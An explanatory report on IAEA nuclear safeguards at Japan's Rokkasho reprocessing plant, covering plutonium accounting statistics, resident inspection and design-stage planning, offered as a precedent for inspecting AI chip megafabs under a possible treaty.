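# Nuclear safeguards at Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant as a precedent for inspecting very large chip factories

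## What Rokkasho and a megafab are, and why they are compared

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant stands in a village on the Pacific side of Aomori Prefecture, at the northern end of Japan's main island. It is meant to recover plutonium and uranium from the used fuel of Japanese nuclear power stations so that reactors can use them again. Because plutonium can also be used in nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that inspects civil nuclear programmes, has designed a more elaborate inspection system for Rokkasho than for any other single plant. The system includes dedicated instruments, an on-site laboratory and a plan for inspectors to be present at all hours. Such measures are called safeguards, and the IAEA uses them to check that a state uses its nuclear material and plants only as it has declared.

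If governments ever agreed to limit the chips that run artificial intelligence, someone would have to inspect the very large factories that make them. Rokkasho is the closest thing to a precedent for this, because inspectors are stationed at a single enormous, secretive and expensive industrial site.

### What the plant does

Fuel for a power reactor is uranium oxide pellets in metal tubes, bundled into assemblies. After a few years in the reactor, most of the uranium remains, about 1 per cent of the fuel has become plutonium, and a few per cent has become intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing separates the three. Machines shear the assemblies into short pieces, nitric acid dissolves the fuel out of the metal, and an organic solvent draws the uranium and plutonium out of the acid, leaving the waste behind. The operator mixes the waste into molten glass, which sets in steel canisters.

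Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), which owns and runs the plant, modelled it on the French works at La Hague but changed the last step. According to *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, Rokkasho delivers its plutonium as a powder of half plutonium oxide and half uranium oxide, because Japanese policy is to keep separated plutonium to a minimum. A plant under construction next door will turn the powder into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. The dilution changes little for an inspector, because a state could separate the two elements again with ordinary chemistry, and the IAEA puts the mixture in the same class as plutonium itself.

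At full capacity, Rokkasho would take in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, measured by the weight of the uranium in the fuel before it went into the reactor. Sekiguchi (2014), in *Politics and Japan's Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, estimated that Japan's reactors would discharge more than this, about 1,000 tonnes a year, if all those then officially listed were running.

Japan's power companies own 90 per cent of JNFL, and heavy industry, banks and trading houses hold the rest. Construction of the plant began in 1993. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again*, the estimated construction cost has since reached 3.7 trillion yen (about $25 billion), and the estimated cost of the whole project, including dismantling and forty years of operation, has reached 15.6 trillion yen.

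### How much plutonium

Published figures for the plant's yearly plutonium output range from about 4 to 9 tonnes, and much of the disagreement arises because some figures cover all the plutonium and others only the fissile part. Plutonium from a power reactor is a blend of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. Two of them, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, are fissile, meaning they split readily in an ordinary reactor. Fuel designers care mostly about the fissile part, but safeguards inspectors count the total because a weapon could use the whole blend.

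Sekiguchi gives 4 tons of plutonium a year but does not specify whether this is total or fissile plutonium. According to the World Nuclear Association, JNFL had reprocessed 425 tonnes of fuel in the plant's test runs by March 2015 and obtained 3.6 tonnes of plutonium in mixed powder, of which 2.3 tonnes was fissile. Scaled up to 800 tonnes of fuel, this would be 6.8 tonnes of total plutonium and 4.3 tonnes of fissile plutonium, so Sekiguchi's figure must be for fissile plutonium.

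The higher figures are all for total plutonium. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited expects 3.2 tonnes from 400 tonnes of fuel, according to its provisional operating plan, *六ヶ所再処理施設およびＭＯＸ燃料加工施設 暫定操業計画* (2026). That is equivalent to 6.4 tonnes at full capacity. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023) gives a projection of about 6.6 tonnes. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority uses a rounder number in its *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), about 8 tonnes of plutonium in 800 tonnes of fuel. A figure of 9 tonnes must also be a total, because if it counted only fissile plutonium, the fuel would have to hold some 14 tonnes of plutonium, far more than spent fuel of this type contains.

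The fuel itself probably accounts for most of the remaining spread, from 6.4 to 9 tonnes. JNFL notes that the yield depends on the type of fuel and on when the plant treats it. Fuel that has spent longer in a reactor holds more plutonium. Longer storage reduces the amount, because half of the plutonium-241 decays about every fourteen years. The regulator's figure of 8 tonnes of total plutonium a year is the right one for safeguards calculations, because the inspection system has to be able to handle that much even if the operator expects to separate about a fifth less.

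### The plant's condition in late 2026

Rokkasho has not yet operated commercially. JNFL began testing the plant with spent fuel in March 2006 and planned to start commercial operation in November 2008. By January 2008 it had treated 331 tonnes, more than three-quarters of all the fuel the plant has processed in its tests. The furnaces that turn liquid waste into glass then failed because they could not handle impurities in the liquid. JNFL stopped them in October 2008 and had them redesigned. The company was ready to try again in October 2013. By then, Japan had set up a new regulator in response to the Fukushima Daiichi accident, and new safety rules for fuel plants came into force that December.

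The regulator's review has continued in some form ever since. In July 2024 Aomori Prefecture recorded construction as about 99 per cent complete and the tests with real fuel as about 96 per cent complete. But JNFL still has to show on paper, system by system, that a plant it designed decades ago meets present standards for earthquakes, tornadoes, fires and severe accidents.

The official completion date is "during fiscal year 2026", which ends in March 2027. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) set that target in August 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants*. The date had by then moved 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), and few of those involved seem to expect this one to hold. Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, told reporters in the spring of 2026 that completion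 would definitely slip again. In July an official of the national energy agency visited him to warn of a possible delay, according to Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026). JNFL had not withdrawn the date by early August but promised to report promptly if the schedule had to change, according to minutes in the papers accompanying its monthly progress report, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026). A month later the company was still preparing its amended design application, according to the record of a 7 September review meeting in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026).

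Even on the current plan, Rokkasho will not run at full capacity for years. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited intends to treat the first 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal year 2027, reach 400 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030 and reach 800 tonnes a year around fiscal 2032. The test runs treated 425 tonnes, little more than half of one full year's work. Rokkasho is therefore a limited precedent, because the IAEA and Japan have designed full-scale safeguards for the plant, installed them and tested them on real plutonium, but have never had to keep them going through years of operation at capacity.

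### Who inspects it

Japan has no nuclear weapons and, as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Its agreement with the agency came into force in 1977. France and Britain, where the earlier large commercial reprocessing plants stand, are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and have no such duty. This is part of the reason Rokkasho was an unusually large job for the IAEA. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the IAEA does more verification in the field in Japan than in any other country.

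Two Japanese bodies work alongside the IAEA. One is the Japan Safeguards Office, a branch of the Nuclear Regulation Authority with headquarters in Tokyo and a regional office at Rokkasho. It is legally responsible for collecting the operators' declarations, sending them to the IAEA through the foreign ministry, arranging inspections with everyone concerned and securing the resources for them. Its officials also take part when the IAEA checks that a plant matches its declared design or asks to look at a place for signs of undeclared activity.

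The office's contractor, the Nuclear Material Control Center, does most of the routine work. The Center is a foundation outside the government, but the government supplies most of its budget. In 2018 it had about 160 staff across Tokyo, Tokai and Rokkasho. It has processed the country's nuclear accounts since 1977 and carried out state inspections since 1999. When JNFL reports a movement of plutonium, the Center checks the report against earlier ones and those of other plants, queries anything odd, and puts the data into the IAEA's format.

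The three bodies meet every day at Rokkasho. The IAEA and the Center have also run the on-site laboratory together since 2005. They may analyse a sample jointly or separately, but each evaluates the results itself. This separation matters because the IAEA's conclusion is about Japan, and other governments would have little reason to trust it if it relied on Japan's own assurances.

### What inspectors have to establish

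How hard a nuclear plant is to inspect depends first on whether its material stays in pieces that someone can count. An ordinary power reactor is an item facility. Its fuel arrives, burns and leaves as whole assemblies with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them, read the numbers and seal the container. A bulk facility handles material as liquid, powder or gas, which inspectors have to measure instead. Rokkasho handles material in both forms. In mid-2014, by Sekiguchi's account, its storage pools held 12,008 countable pieces of spent fuel. After the plant cuts up an assembly and dissolves it in acid, the plutonium moves in solution through pipes and tanks behind heavy shielding, and inspectors can't count it as items again until it has been made into powder and put in cans.

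Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA's unit for this is the significant quantity, the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms. A plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year therefore handles 1,000 significant quantities, or about one every nine hours if the flow were even.

To find out whether any is missing, the operator periodically closes the books, as a shop does at stocktaking, and the inspectors check the result. The difference between what the books require and what the instruments find is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

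MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose an area of the plant starts a period with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 700 and sends out 650. According to the records, it should then hold 550. If measurement finds 547, the MUF is 3 kilograms. That alone is not evidence of theft. Plutonium clings to the inside of pipes and every instrument has some error, so the MUF of a bulk facility is almost never exactly zero. In an item facility, by contrast, even one missing assembly is unambiguous and has to be explained. At a plant as large as Rokkasho, an error of a small fraction of the throughput can exceed 8 kilograms.

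Inspectors also have to detect a diversion soon enough for the discovery to be useful. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on how long a state would need to turn a given material into weapon parts. The standard goal is detection within three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which a state would first have to reprocess, and within one month for separated plutonium and the mixed powder that Rokkasho makes. At full capacity, more than eighty significant quantities would pass through the plant in a month, so a yearly stocktaking could not meet the one-month goal by itself.

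### Chips, scanners and megafabs

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon that is 300 millimetres across in all advanced plants. Over about three months, the wafer goes through many hundreds of steps that build up transistors and wiring layer by layer. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern of light onto a photosensitive coating, and other machines etch away or deposit material following that pattern. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into separate chips. One wafer yields at most about sixty of the largest AI processors, including faulty ones. The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production in a month.

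The finest layers need an EUV scanner, a machine that prints with extreme-ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Older machines use 193-nanometre light and still print the coarser layers of the same chip. To make EUV light, a laser strikes tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass both absorb this light, so the scanner has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. A scanner is about the size of a bus and costs well over $100 million. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of them. A megafab, which the industry also calls a "gigafab", is a very large fab site that starts about 100,000 wafers a month or has dozens of EUV scanners.

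A treaty to limit AI chips might send inspectors into megafabs for much the same reason that the IAEA goes to Rokkasho. Training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so capping chips would be one way to cap training. Finished chips are small and easy to move, and a government could try to hide some by spreading them over many buildings. The fabs that can make them are few, large and hard to conceal, and they depend on machines from one supplier. If inspectors knew how many wafers had gone in, which designs the scanners had printed and where the finished chips had gone, they would have a starting figure for checking every later declaration, just as plutonium accounting begins where the plutonium is first separated from the fuel. The parallel is inexact. Plutonium is one substance with an agreed dangerous amount, while a fab may print telephone processors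 and AI processors on the same machines in the same week, and nobody has agreed on a significant quantity of chips. Wafers and scanners can also be counted one by one, unlike dissolved plutonium, so a fab may be easier to inspect. As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI chips, and no international inspectorate has a right to enter a fab.

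## Deciding whether a plant needs resident inspectors

Keeping inspectors at a remote plant all year is expensive, so an inspectorate first has to ask whether it could do without them. The cheapest alternative is a yearly audit, in which the operator takes inventory and a visiting team checks the figures. This works only if a dangerous loss of material would stand out in the accounts, which it would not at a plant of Rokkasho's size.

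### The smallest loss that accounts can reveal

The material unaccounted for, or MUF, combines four measured amounts, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) labels PB (opening stock), X (additions), Y (removals) and PE (closing stock). Each measurement has some error, so the MUF has an error too. Inspectors express it as a standard deviation, written σMUF, which describes how far the MUF would typically stray from zero if nothing were missing. If the four errors are independent, their squares add up:

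σMUF² = σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²

A large reprocessing plant handles much more material in a year than it holds in stock, so its annual σMUF is roughly a fixed percentage of its throughput. The IAEA expects 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing, which would give Rokkasho a σMUF of 80 kilograms on a throughput of 8,000 kilograms a year.

Inspectors then have to choose an alarm level. Suppose they investigate whenever the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, which here is 132 kilograms. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, chance alone will set off a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years when nothing is missing. Now suppose that someone really has taken 132 kilograms. The measured MUF will scatter around that figure, and half the time it will fall below the alarm level. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher, or 3.29 in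 all:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × 1% × 8,000 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. The physicist Marvin Miller did the same calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kilograms, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). Miller's result implies a throughput of about 7,500 kilograms. With the 6,400 kilograms that the operator, JNFL, expects, the result would be 211 kilograms, or 26 significant quantities.

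A yearly balance is therefore almost useless for detecting the theft of a single bomb's worth. If 8 kilograms are missing, the chance of an alarm is about 6 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing. To detect 8 kilograms reliably, the operator would have to close the balance to within 0.03 per cent, about 33 times better than the IAEA expects. Nakhleh (1997) also concluded in *Addressing the Implications of the Japanese Fuel Cycle Through Transparency* that errors would have to be well below 1 per cent of throughput and that this would be very hard.

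Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms in exchange for greater sensitivity, as airports do. The gain would be small, because even with a false alarm in one balance out of five, the smallest detectable loss would still be 199 kilograms. At the stricter false-alarm rate of 1 per cent suggested in the IAEA's glossary, it would be 318 kilograms.

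The IAEA derived the 1 per cent error from operating experience in the 1970s, along with 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel and 25 per cent for separate waste stores. Lyman points out that the value for reprocessing was the same in 2001 as in Miller's day, and takes this as a sign that measurement had barely improved. The value was still the same in 2022, but an unrevised benchmark is weak evidence about present instruments. The agency publishes separate accuracy values for individual methods of weighing, sampling and analysis, and has updated them regularly since 1993. According to the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), it starts from more than thirty years of inspectors' measurements paired with states' declarations, and outside experts then agree on what an ordinary laboratory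 should achieve. Those values apply to single measurements, so they do not directly replace the 1 per cent for a whole plant. The conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because even at half the benchmark error, 132 kilograms, or 16 significant quantities, could go missing from Rokkasho before detection became likely.

A state could exploit this margin without falsifying any records. In what the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the diverter removes material, lets the books record the shortfall and relies on others to attribute it to measurement error. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that the chance of detecting this is low when a very large throughput makes σMUF, the uncertainty in MUF, large. A diverter could also shrink the recorded shortfall by overstating how much plutonium went into the waste, which is much harder to measure than the product.

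### Closing the books more often

If a plant handles too much material in a year to measure accurately enough, the natural remedy is to account for the material over shorter periods. The IAEA calls this near-real-time accountancy. The operator keeps a running record of stocks and flows, with the error of each measurement, and passes it to the inspectors almost at once. They can then calculate a material balance every month or week without waiting for the operator to stop and empty the plant. Researchers began studying the method at Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai in 1978, and the IAEA introduced it there in 1991.

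In theory, shorter periods bring a large improvement. The table applies the same 1 per cent error and the same 3.29 standard deviations to them, assuming that the plant runs evenly all year.

| Period of the balance | Plutonium processed | σMUF | Smallest detectable loss | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg | 33 |
| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg | 2.7 |
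| Ten days | 219 kg | 2.2 kg | 7.2 kg | 0.9 |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5.1 kg | 0.6 |

The detectable loss falls below 8 kilograms when the balance period is shorter than about 11 days, which is consistent with the IAEA's plan for Rokkasho. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007) reports that the agency had used 30-day balances at reprocessing plants in Japan, Belgium and Germany. It did not expect a 30-day balance to meet the 8-kilogram goal at Rokkasho, so it planned one every seven to ten days. The report came from a team at the American national laboratories, and several members had worked on the Rokkasho project.

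The table is too optimistic because it leaves out the stock inside the plant. Little plutonium flows through in a week, but the tanks and pipes are still full, and the error in measuring their contents is no smaller over a shorter period. Suppose the process holds 500 kilograms and the operator can measure it to 1 per cent. Then the opening and closing stocks each carry an error of 5 kilograms. The weekly σMUF becomes √(5² + 5² + 1.5²), or about 7.2 kilograms, and the smallest detectable loss rises from 5 kilograms to 24. Some of the error would cancel out if measurements of the same tanks were wrong by the same amount at the start and end of the week.

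Measuring the stock is also difficult in practice. A proper stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, according to Lyman, so the operator cannot do one every week and has to measure the plutonium while it is moving. Some of it is in extraction columns and evaporators, where it cannot be measured directly, so JNFL built scale models of both to work out formulas for estimating their contents. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, add that Rokkasho's automatic sampling system cannot sample many tanks at once. They say this is why the stock is checked about every ten days, since more frequent checks need fewer samples each.

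A more basic limit is that repeating a measurement partly cancels random errors, which vary from one measurement to the next, but not systematic ones. If a tank's calibration is off by half a per cent, the measurement of every batch that passes through it will be off by half a per cent in the same direction, however often the operator closes the books.

The σMUF for a full year depends on whether the errors in the twelve monthly balances are random or systematic. If all the errors were random and independent, the yearly σMUF would be √12 × 6.7, or 23 kilograms, and inspectors could detect a loss of 76 kilograms. If all the errors were systematic, the yearly σMUF would be 12 × 6.7, or 80 kilograms, the same as for a single yearly balance. A real plant has both kinds of error, so its σMUF falls between these two values.

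Frequent balances therefore help most against what the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, the removal of a significant quantity in one go. They help much less against protracted diversion, in which someone takes a little at a time. A loss of half a kilogram a week would be only a third of one per cent of Rokkasho's flow, and it would look much like the bias from a slightly miscalibrated tank. Over a year it would come to 26 kilograms, enough for three bombs by the IAEA's measure. Operators can look for such a bias by measuring standards of known content, but part of it always remains unknown.

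More tests also produce more false alarms. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on each of 52 weekly balances, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 per cent. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to raise the weekly alarm threshold, which would increase the smallest detectable loss in the table's last row from 5.1 to 7.3 kilograms.

An accident at Thorp, a reprocessing plant of similar size at Sellafield in England, showed how slow such a system can be. In 2001 the operator, BNFL, and officials of Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described near-real-time accountancy at Thorp as fully operational. Lyman recounts that by the spring of 2005, a pipe feeding one of the plant's measuring tanks had leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The plant's accountants noticed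 the loss before any safety instrument gave a warning, but by then the leak had been going on for eight months without the operator or, as far as Lyman could establish, the inspectors noticing. BNFL said afterwards that its accounting system was not designed to follow material in anything close to real time. The case is not an exact parallel, since Thorp's inspection arrangements differed from Rokkasho's and nobody was trying to steal the liquid.

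### Why smaller plants had resident inspectors too

The IAEA used continuous inspection at two small reprocessing plants, which would not have needed it if the statistical limit were the only reason for it. The Karlsruhe plant in Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, treated about 30 tonnes of fuel a year and separated about 300 kilograms of plutonium. Tokai could treat about 100 tonnes a year, which would yield about 1,000 kilograms if its fuel were as rich in plutonium as Rokkasho's. The last column of this table gives the longest period over which a balance with a 1 per cent error could still reveal the loss of 8 kilograms.

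| Plant | Fuel a year | Plutonium a year | Smallest loss detectable in a year | Longest useful balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 30 t | 300 kg | 10 kg | about 10 months |
| Tokai | 100 t | about 1,000 kg | 33 kg | about 3 months |
| Rokkasho | 800 t | 8,000 kg | 263 kg | 11 days |

By this arithmetic, a monthly balance would have met both the quantity and timeliness goals at Karlsruhe and Tokai. Yet Ehinger and Johnson report that inspectors at Karlsruhe were on duty or on call at all times, and that the IAEA covered every shift at Tokai whenever the plant was running.

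At a reprocessing plant, the operator measures a batch of dissolved fuel in a tank and then sends it into the process, where it mixes with other batches. An inspector who arrives a month later can still recount fuel assemblies but can no longer measure that batch. To check the operator's figure independently, inspectors have to watch the measurement, take a sample or have a trustworthy instrument in place at the time.

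The IAEA first inspected a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley in New York State. Power companies had a financial interest in how much plutonium the plant's operator recovered from their fuel, so they usually sent agents to witness the important measurements and note the readings. Some agents also took samples to their own laboratories. The IAEA copied the companies. Its inspectors lived near the plant while it treated two batches of fuel that the United States had offered as a trial, and came in whenever an important measurement was due.

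The IAEA's standard agreement with countries that have given up nuclear weapons allows for resident inspectors. At plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, it may in practice permit enough inspection effort for continuous inspection. The IAEA defines continuous inspection by its purpose, which is to keep an unbroken knowledge of stocks and flows, so inspectors need not be inside the plant every minute. Rokkasho would probably have had resident inspectors even at a tenth of its size, but its size also created a need for evidence beyond the plant's material accounts.

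### Can anyone safeguard Rokkasho?

Critics of the plant doubted that any such evidence would be good enough. Greenpeace argued in *Planning for failure* (2004) that the planned safeguards could not detect the deliberate removal of large quantities of plutonium each year. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), by the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress, noted that the US Department of Energy had said 4 kilograms of plutonium was enough for a weapon, half of the IAEA's significant quantity. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, the 263 kilograms that a yearly balance could miss would count as enough for 66 weapons.

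One of Lyman's examples was a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, where powder stuck to the inside of the equipment. By 1994, the MUF had reached 69 kilograms. The operator could measure the stuck powder in place only to within about 15 per cent, or some 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing. The agency asked the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public, then spent about $100 million recovering the powder and replacing equipment. By November 1996, the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

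Japan announced in 2003 that the plutonium measured at the Tokai reprocessing plant since operations began was 206 kilograms less than the estimated amount in the fuel received. A few months later it accounted for 147 kilograms of the difference, saying that 106 had gone into liquid waste, 12 had stayed in the metal tubes of the fuel, and 29 had decayed into another element. That left 59 kilograms unexplained, and Lyman doubted that anyone could know the other figures so precisely.

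The two cases show that an operator and an inspectorate can argue about a discrepancy for years, even though the goal for separated plutonium is to detect diversion within a month. Neither case is evidence of theft, and both plants belonged to a country that was cooperating with the IAEA.

The IAEA once used a looser target for large plants, based on what accounting could realistically detect, but had dropped it by 1991. Lyman suspected that the change was meant to hide an embarrassing number. But defenders of the Rokkasho system who were close to the project acknowledge the limits of accounting. Ehinger and Johnson write that the project's planners always knew their measurements could not statistically detect the loss of one significant quantity from a commercial-scale plant. To compensate, the IAEA added measures meant to give assurance of "Operations as Declared".

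With these measures, inspectors check whether the plant ran as the operator declared, as well as whether the totals agree. If the operator declares that one tank emptied into another at a certain hour, the level in the first should have fallen and the level in the second should have risen to match. Dozens of monitoring systems record such events. Inspectors also take samples between the monthly checks, visit parts of the plant at short notice and look at operating records. They can compare the mix of elements in the waste with what the declared fuel should have produced.

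This makes theft harder because plutonium has to leave by a physical route, and a diverter would have to falsify every record along it consistently. The material at the front of the plant is also bulky. The liquid that leaked at Thorp held about 2.3 kilograms of plutonium per cubic metre, so a diverter would have to move about 3.5 cubic metres of intensely radioactive acid to obtain 8 kilograms. At the end of the process, the same amount of plutonium fits into about 18 kilograms of finished powder. Surveillance therefore matters most after the plutonium is separated and before the operator seals it in cans that inspectors can count.

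The reply is convincing against Greenpeace's claim about large quantities. The figure of 263 kilograms applies only if the yearly balance is the sole check. Diverting that much plutonium would mean moving more than 100 cubic metres of dissolved fuel or nearly 600 kilograms of powder past working monitors and resident inspectors over a year, which would be very difficult. The leak at Thorp shows that the monitors have to work and that someone has to look at the results.

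The reply is weaker against a slow diversion of small amounts. A camera recording or a surprise visit is hard to translate into a probability of detection, so the combined system has no figure to compare with the 95 per cent that accounting aims for. Lyman had found no report on Rokkasho that claimed the system could meet the IAEA's detection goals. Durst and colleagues thought that accounting and the added measures could together meet such goals at future plants. But they reported that in 2007 sample results at Rokkasho were still arriving late and inspectors were analysing much of the tank data by hand. Nobody yet knows whether inspectors could keep up with a year of such data if the plant ran at full capacity.

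Some of the remaining weaknesses in safeguards persist by choice. NPPP (2014), a non-proliferation research project at the University of Texas, found that experts had discussed ways to improve safeguards for decades. It blamed the lack of action on industry's dislike of intrusive inspections, governments' concern for their sovereignty, and cost.

Lyman's most serious objection is that the Rokkasho system would probably fail in a hostile country, which is where safeguards matter most. Lyman infers this from members of the system's design team, who said that its success depended above all on open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. The objection is largely right about the measurements, since a hostile operator could delay samples, dispute results and blame faulty equipment. But a withdrawal of cooperation is also a warning. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts that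 North Korea at first let the IAEA visit places it had not formally declared, but that this openness broke down when the agency began to pursue discrepancies in the country's plutonium production. Resident inspectors would notice such a change within a day or two, whereas a visiting team might learn of it only when its next visit was refused.

### Four questions for any plant

Experience at these plants suggests four questions an inspectorate can ask about any site before deciding whether to station inspectors there. None of the questions is specific to plutonium, so they also apply to chip factories.

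1. Do inspectors measure the controlled thing or count it? Where they count, they can repeat the count on the next visit, provided that the objects are still there and still identifiable. Where they measure a flow, every batch offers only one chance to check it.

2. How much of a day's output is a dangerous amount? At Rokkasho, 8 kilograms is a little over a third of a day's output. At Tokai it was about three days' output, and at Karlsruhe nearly ten. For a plant that measures to 1 per cent, multiplying this number by 30 gives the longest useful balance period in days. A plant that measures ten times more accurately can wait ten times as long. The question has no answer until governments agree on what amount is dangerous.

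3. How fast must inspectors find misuse? The answer depends on what a cheat would do next. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything prepared would need one to three weeks to turn plutonium oxide or mixed powder into metal bomb parts, and one to three months if it started from spent fuel. Where the time allowed is several months, an inspectorate can rely on visits. Where it is a few weeks, the visits come so close together that the team might as well live nearby.

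4. Can anyone see the process from outside? Nakhleh suggested that Japan could publish Rokkasho's operating schedules and its use of water and electricity, and let others sample the gases from its chimney, which carry traces of how long the fuel spent in a reactor. Outsiders could then check whether the plant was running as declared, but they still could not tell whether 8 kilograms had gone astray inside. Visibility does not necessarily improve with newer technology, either. Inspectors at Karlsruhe could see what the plant was doing at a glance from its paper chart recorders, while at later plants they had to search through databases.

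The case for resident inspectors is strongest when the controlled material flows through the plant in bulk, a dangerous amount is a small part of the output, misuse must be detected quickly, and it would look normal from outside. Rokkasho meets all four conditions. Karlsruhe did not meet the second, since a dangerous amount was more than a week's output, but the IAEA still inspected it continuously. That condition therefore should not decide the matter by itself. Visits should be the default for a plant that makes countable objects, but that default may not hold if the objects leave the site, or can no longer be identified, before the next visit.

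## Agreeing the inspection system while the plant is being designed

Inspectors based at a plant need room for their instruments, routes for their cables and tanks they can measure accurately. The builders of a reprocessing plant have to provide these before the first fuel arrives, because afterwards nobody can work in the cells, the thick-walled concrete rooms that hold the radioactive equipment. In the 1970s, a state did not have to send the IAEA a new plant's design information until six months before start-up. By then, as Ehinger and Johnson point out, the plant was built and its operator was probably testing it, so inspection equipment had to go wherever it would fit. The IAEA began planning for Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction started.

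### The LASCAR forum

The IAEA had no plant of this size to copy. The United States had built a larger one at Barnwell, South Carolina, by the late 1970s, and American laboratories tested safeguards instruments there. But the US government suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, and Barnwell closed in 1983. That left Karlsruhe and Tokai as starting points, and together they could treat only about a sixth as much fuel as Rokkasho.

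Many outside Japan doubted that the IAEA could safeguard a large reprocessing plant. In 1987 the Japanese government offered the agency extra money to study the problem, which paid for much of a forum called LASCAR, short for Large Scale Reprocessing. The forum formally opened in October 1988, according to *Safeguards in the chemical separation area of a reprocessing plant*, a paper from British Nuclear Fuels. More than 50 experts took part, from governments, laboratories and companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and from the IAEA and Euratom. They held 19 sessions over four years and finished in May 1992, according to Kurihara's *The Conclusions of the LASCAR Forum*. The IAEA published the results that year as *Report of the Lascar Forum*.

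The forum's main conclusion was that a wide range of techniques was available for safeguarding large commercial plants effectively. Its members were not neutral, because industry had a large voice. The British delegation typically consisted of one official and two people from industry, according to a minister's answer to Parliament in Hansard (1992). But the forum accepted that the limits of measurement restricted what accounting could do, so continuous monitoring of the process became the centrepiece of the Rokkasho system, according to Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*.

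LASCAR made seven recommendations. The state should hand over design information early, and the operator should draw up material balances frequently. Inspectors should use seals and cameras wherever possible, with two independent systems where material was hard to reach, so that they would not have to measure it again. They should have a laboratory on the site and computers to collect their data. All the parties should work out what research they still needed. Finally, the forum preferred inspectors to have their own instruments, but accepted that a shortage of space or money might force them to share the operator's, provided that they could authenticate the data.

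Sharing turned out to be much harder than the forum expected. LASCAR had called for authentication in 1992, but no one turned that principle into a specification that a manufacturer could follow. Most of the shared systems at Rokkasho arrived with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the cost significantly. Ehinger and Johnson now recommend separate instruments for the operator, the state and the IAEA wherever possible.

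### The project office

In 1991, while LASCAR was still meeting, the IAEA opened a project office for Rokkasho in its safeguards department. In its early years, the office identified the monitoring systems the plant would need and organised checks of its design. Later it refined the inspection procedures and developed software. By the final stage, the team had about 35 members from the agency's inspection, technical, computing and planning sections and its laboratory near Vienna. They worked alongside consultants, contractors and interns. The team also included "cost-free experts", specialists whom outside bodies lend to the IAEA at their own expense.

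JNFL sent one such expert to Vienna, and Ehinger and Johnson say this did much to keep communication with Japan prompt and clear. The arrangement was also unusually close for an inspectorate and a company it was preparing to inspect. The IAEA might have to do without that help if it trusted the operator less.

Five people led the project between 1991 and 2006, an average of three years each. The IAEA's staff changes continually, which Ehinger and Johnson see as a lasting difficulty for projects of this length. The operator and the state have to negotiate for years with a succession of IAEA staff.

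### Checking the plant against its drawings

Design information verification means checking on site that a plant matches its declared drawings and continues to match them. An undeclared pipe could carry plutonium solution around the tank where inspectors measure it, and no measurement at that tank would reveal the loss. The IAEA could not check every relevant feature of a plant as large as Rokkasho, so it ranked the features by importance. It checked every feature in the most important group and only a small random sample in the least important.

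The tanks show how the ranking worked. JNFL, the operator, had to calibrate each of the hundreds of vessels that its control system would monitor. IAEA staff reviewed the design information and concluded that slightly fewer than 100 of them mattered for safeguards.

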